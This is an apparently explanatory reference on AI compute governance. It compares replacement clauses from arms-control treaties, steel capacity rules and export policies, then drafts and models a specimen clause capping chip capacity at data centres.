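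Unregistered chips weaken a replacement clause because an owner could use them as hidden capacity, or register them late and claim credit for retiring them. A simple remedy for late registration is to give credit only for chips on a list fixed in advance, as China did with steel furnaces.

Hidden capacity has no such remedy, but it need not grow if governments track all new production. They would then have to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement begins. *The Closing Window* (2026) therefore argues that governments should start locating chips now, before they spread further. It also suggests selling fewer chips directly to small buyers, who could rent computing from large data centres instead.

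Old hidden chips could remain a problem even as registered ones improve. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) explains that newer training methods can combine different kinds of hardware, so an owner could add old unregistered chips to new registered ones and exceed a limit without the regulator's knowledge. Inspectors also could not rely on hidden chips wearing out, given the low failure rate that Zeoli found.

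## How the clauses compare, and how one could be drafted

Inspectors can enforce only what a clause specifies, and most existing texts omit something that a cap on chips would need. The table compares eight of these texts.

| Text | What it counts | When an owner may replace | Test of equivalence | Ratio | Timing | Old unit | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington treaty, 1922 | Battleships, by weight | At 20 years, or after accidental loss | At most 35,000 tons and 16-inch guns | Within a national total | Set years for laying keels | Disabled within 6 months, scrapped within 18 | Other signatories, from notices |
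| SALT I, 1972 | Missile launchers | At will | Silo dimensions up by 10–15% at most | One for one | Dismantling starts at the new submarine's sea trials | Dismantled within 4 months | Satellites and a joint commission |
| US Clean Air Act | Emissions | At will if emissions do not rise | Emissions before and after | None | Permit before work | No rule | EPA, states and courts |
| Chinese steel rules, 2026 | Rated furnace capacity | When building a furnace | Tonnes a year | Usually 1.5 retired for 1 built | Construction starts within 24 months | Must close | Provincial authorities |
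| License Exception RPL | Parts and whole units | When defective; parts also when worn | No improvement | One for one | Prompt | Destroyed or returned | Supplier, under BIS rules |
| AI Data Center Moratorium Act (bill) | Data centres and their equipment | Not stated | "Upgrading" barred but undefined | None | Until Congress ends the freeze | Limits on export and reuse | Secretary of Energy |
| Savannah moratorium | Electrical capacity | At will | Site stays below 10 megawatts | None | While the moratorium lasts | No rule | City staff |
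| Machine Intelligence Research Institute draft | Chips at declared sites, without a cap | At will | None | None | 14 days' notice of transfers | Counts until certified destroyed | Coalition's technical body |

RPL has the strictest test of equivalence, but it works only while somebody still sells a matching unit. The Washington treaty controls timing best, and only the steel rules require owners to give up more than they gain. A clause for chips could borrow from all three.

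The steel rules are weakest on enforcement. Provincial authorities verify the swaps and report on themselves every year, according to SMM's *China Tightens Steel Capacity Swap Rules* (2026). Caixin notes that local governments care most about investment and jobs, so they have little reason to find that a new mill breaks the rules. An agreement on chips should not leave verification to a government that benefits from the extra capacity.

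Proposals for AI agreements deal more with how owners use chips than with how many they may acquire. Only two of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include a cap on chip production: the draft by Scher and colleagues, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025).

### What to count

A limit on the number of chips is the easiest to check but allows the most growth. A limit on power still allows growth through more efficient chips, and a limit on processing performance allows growth in memory. Limiting several quantities at once closes these gaps, but the owner then loses capacity on some measures to stay level on others. Under a cap on 16-bit performance alone, 39,600 GB300 chips can replace 100,000 H100s. If total memory may not rise either, the number falls to about 28,800, and the owner loses more than a quarter of its 16-bit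 performance.

Al Ramiah and colleagues would keep the main limit simple. They consider memory speed and the connections between chips too complex and variable to trigger a pause in training, though useful for secondary checks. This objection is weaker for a replacement clause, because an inspector only has to compare two known chip models. Scher and colleagues count both memory and processing speed, but judge that processing speed matters more overall. Using both measures seems a reasonable compromise.

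When no matching chip is on sale, an owner could install a faster one and run it slowly. The draft by Scher and colleagues would let the technical body restrict chips' speed and memory bandwidth to prevent prohibited work. A replacement clause could use the same power, but this would be risky because the owner might remove the restriction. A GB300 chip held to 40% of its speed does the work of one H100, and removing the restriction would give its owner the equivalent of another one and a half H100s. Inspectors should therefore count such a chip at full speed unless nobody can remove the restriction.

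### Failure, age or choice

Allowing replacement only after failure stops owners from upgrading by choice. It also wastes electricity. The 39,600 GB300 chips that match 100,000 H100s need about 84 megawatts instead of 137, but the owner could not switch to them while the old chips still worked.

A minimum age delays upgrades without limiting their size. Negotiators can lengthen it later, as the naval powers did. The 1936 London treaty treated a battleship as over-age at 26 years, up from 20 in the 1922 treaty, according to NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*. The 1922 treaty also classed all aircraft carriers that existed or were under construction in November 1921 as "experimental" and let navies replace them at any age (H.M. Stationery Office, *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, 1924). A similar exception for chips would be dangerous, because AI companies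 could describe almost any new generation as experimental.

Free choice is less dangerous if the clause limits the share of chips an owner may replace each year. A yearly limit prevents a sudden jump and puts little burden on the owner, since few companies replace a whole fleet at once in normal times.

Owners may also accept stricter terms for upgrades if simple repairs are easy. The October 2025 draft of China's steel rules, in the translation of the MIIT text, lets a steelmaker overhaul a furnace on site at a ratio of 1:1 if the furnace's type and capacity stay the same, while most other projects need a ratio of 1.5:1. A chip clause could let owners replace failed chips with matching ones at any time, and apply the yearly share only to upgrades.

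### Old chips, spares and unused rights

Requiring the owner to retire the old chips before switching on the new ones prevents both sets from running together. The steel draft similarly requires old equipment to be dismantled before new production begins. At a data centre, this rule would interrupt service, but replacing chips in small batches limits the interruption. If a company replaces 25,000 chips a year in batches of 1,000, and each batch takes a week, the rule keeps fewer than 500 chips out of service on average.

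An owner who destroys old chips also loses their resale value. A clause could allow sales to other owners covered by the same cap, provided the buyer retires equal capacity. This would keep useful hardware running, but inspectors would have to track every chip sold to its new site.

The 1979 SALT II treaty deals with stored weapons more thoroughly than SALT I. In the text published by the American Presidency Project, its limits cover weapons "in reserve, in storage, or mothballed" and those under repair, until their owner dismantles them. Neither side may keep more missiles at its launch sites than it needs for normal deployment, or develop systems for reloading launchers rapidly. The equivalent of such a system for AI is a warehouse of chips beside an empty, powered data hall. The treaty also bars each side from having more weapons under construction than a normal schedule requires.

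Parties could dispute what "normal" means, so a number would be better. An allowance of 1%, or 1,000 spares for 100,000 H100s, would cover more than a year of failures at the rate Zeoli found. If an operator needed 5% extra hardware to keep large jobs running, most of it would have to count towards the cap.

Replacement credit should go only to units that contribute capacity. The MIIT draft excludes furnaces that ran for fewer than 90 days a year in two consecutive years, but a furnace that ran for 91 days still qualifies. For chips, the test can be simpler, because a cap on computing limits what chips can do rather than how much they are used. A chip that works can fairly earn credit even if it has been idle, while a chip that no longer works should earn none.

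Unused rights should lapse, because a company that saves four years of them can reach 6.3 times its original capacity in the fourth year instead of 4.2 times. But owners will then hurry to use a right before it expires, and may scrap chips they would otherwise have kept.

### A ratio that falls as chips improve

A fixed replacement ratio allows capacity to grow as chips improve. Suppose a clause requires owners to retire 2.5 H100s for each new chip, which keeps capacity constant if the new chips are today's GB300s. If new chips then improve by 36% a year, a company that starts with 100,000 H100s and replaces a quarter of them each year will reach 168,000 H100-equivalents in the fourth year. To hold capacity at 100,000, the clause would have to reduce the number of new chips allowed for each old one by about 26% a year.

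A regulator could publish a new table of ratios each year, or the clause could state the limit as capacity, so that the ratio adjusts automatically. Even then, new number formats and chip designs will require revisions. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that a panel of experts meet regularly to revise limits on computing. They point to the EU's AI Act, which lets the European Commission update its computation thresholds without full parliamentary approval. But quick revision makes consent harder to win, because a company buying chips cannot be sure how many it may install next year.

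No practical ratio can also offset better software. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. To offset this, an owner of 100,000 H100s would have to cut its fleet to the equivalent of about 1,200 within four years.

### Projects already under way

A cap that exempts unfinished projects can still allow a large increase in capacity. If the company with 100,000 H100s is building a hall for 50,000 GB300 chips, exempting the hall and its chips would let it add 125,000 H100-equivalents, more than doubling its capacity. The Moratorium Act would prevent this by stopping all work, but it would leave owners with buildings they cannot use.

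A middle course is to let the company finish the hall but count the chips inside like any others. The company could then move old capacity there or use the space for replacements. Its investors would still lose money, and the government might have to compensate them. Scher and colleagues note that the US government can take private property for public use if it pays for it, though they discuss this power as a way to move chips into monitored sites.

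The clause also has to define when a conversion begins. Under SALT II, a silo being converted to hold missiles with several warheads counts against the stricter limit once the work "first definitely indicates" its purpose. For an ordinary data centre, the equivalent sign might be that liquid cooling and high-power racks are being installed. Notice at that stage would give inspectors months of warning, rather than the weeks they might get if notice came when the chips were delivered.

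### A specimen clause

The following clause is an illustration made for this reference. No government or organisation has proposed it, and its numbers are only starting points.

> 1. The measures of a chip's capacity are its total processing performance, in the number format that gives the highest figure, and its memory.
> 2. Every chip counts, whether running, idle, stored or under repair, until an inspector certifies its destruction. A chip that did not work on the register's opening date earns no credit.
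> 3. An owner may replace a chip four years after its installation. These replacements may cover at most a quarter of the owner's processing performance in a calendar year, and any unused share lapses at the end of that year.
> 4. The new chips may exceed the old ones by at most 10% in processing performance and 10% in memory.
> 5. An owner may replace failed chips at any time, singly or together, with chips that do not exceed them on either measure. The new chips take over the old ones' installation dates.
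> 6. Owners replace chips in batches of at most 1% of their processing performance. An inspector must certify the destruction of each batch before the owner switches on its successor.
> 7. Sealed spares do not count, up to 1% of the owner's processing performance. The next approved batch does not count for up to 30 days before its installation.
> 8. An owner may finish a building begun before this clause was published. Chips in that building count like any others.
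> 9. For each replacement, the owner records the model, serial number, location, reason and certificate of destruction.

The last item resembles the records that eCFR lists for repairs to explosives detectors, which also include the type of repair and the recipient.

The rule on failed chips favours large owners. A GB200 chip does the work of about 2.5 H100s, so an owner has to wait for three H100s to fail before it can install one GB200. An owner with 100,000 chips waits little more than a day. A university with 16 might wait decades, and would depend on spares or second-hand chips.

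### The 100,000 H100s under each clause

Suppose the company bought its H100s in four equal yearly batches, and the oldest batch turns four as the clause takes effect. New chips available in the first year do 2.5 times the work of an H100, and each later year's new chips do 36% more than the previous year's. The table gives the resulting capacity in H100-equivalents, measured at 16-bit precision.

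| Clause | After one year | After four years |
|---|---|---|
| Plain one-for-one, a quarter replaced each year | 137,500 | 420,000 |
| Plain one-for-one, everything replaced in years one and four | 250,000 | 629,000 |
| Fixed ratio of 2.5 old chips to one new, a quarter replaced each year | 100,000 | 168,000 |
| Specimen clause | 102,500 | 110,000 |

The figures for the plain clause leave out any retired chips that still run elsewhere.

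Under the specimen, the company gains 10% every four years, or about 2.4% a year. Negotiators could remove the margin, but chips rarely match exactly, so an owner would then usually lose a little capacity with each replacement. The figure of 110,000 is a maximum that assumes the company can still buy GB200s or chips with a similar balance of features. If it bought GB300s instead, their fast 4-bit arithmetic would count against it, leaving it with about 29,000 chips and the 16-bit capacity of only 73,000 H100s.

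Some growth would not be counted. With 43,500 GB200s, the company could perform 2.2 times as many 4-bit operations a second as its H100s performed at 8 bits. Counting raw operations in every format would capture this growth, but it would roughly halve the number of GB200s the company could install.

Efficient chips also leave power unused, since the 29,000 GB300s would need only about 62 of the site's 137 megawatts. If the agreement collapsed, the company could use the spare capacity for new chips and reach about 160,000 H100-equivalents as soon as it obtained them. To prevent this, the clause would have to make owners give up part of their power connection. Few would agree because power is scarce, so inspectors would have to rely on tracking new chips.

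### The case for a loose clause

A loose clause is easier to agree on. SALT I, which gave a broad right to modernise, came into force within five months of being signed. The Senate never approved the more detailed SALT II, though this was more because of the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan than the rules on silos. Satellites were enough to verify SALT I, which set the stage for later nuclear reductions, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. By this argument, an AI cap with generous replacement terms could build the trust and the inspection system that a tighter cap would need.

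Checks would be simpler too, though not as simple as in 1972. Inspectors would still have to enter data centres, but they would not have to test each new model's memory or argue about number formats.

The growth might also be tolerable. The plain clause with yearly replacement multiplies capacity by 4.2 in four years, compared with 81 at the recent rate of threefold growth a year. Rivals could also predict most of the increase. The US rule on H200 exports to China already produces a limit that both sides can track. IAPS's *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s* estimated it at 900,000 chips, rising at first by 150,000 a quarter.

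Supporters of a loose clause can add that software improves much faster than chips, so a long fight over replacement terms may miss the larger source of progress. But gains from software and chips multiply. If software makes each operation three times as useful every year, a fixed stock becomes 81 times as useful in four years. If the stock also grows by 36% a year, the increase is about 277 times.

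Whether that is acceptable depends mostly on how close AI systems are to the abilities the cap is meant to delay. If they are close, even 37.5% more capacity in the first year could matter, and the stricter limits are worth their drawbacks. If the main fear is a sudden lead for one side, a one-for-one rule may be enough, provided it keeps the yearly share, retirement before installation, and the expiry of unused rights. Those three rules don't require agreement on how to measure a chip. They would not reduce the 4.2-fold growth over four years, but they would stop a company from reaching 250,000 H100-equivalents within a few months, or 350,000 if it kept its old chips running.
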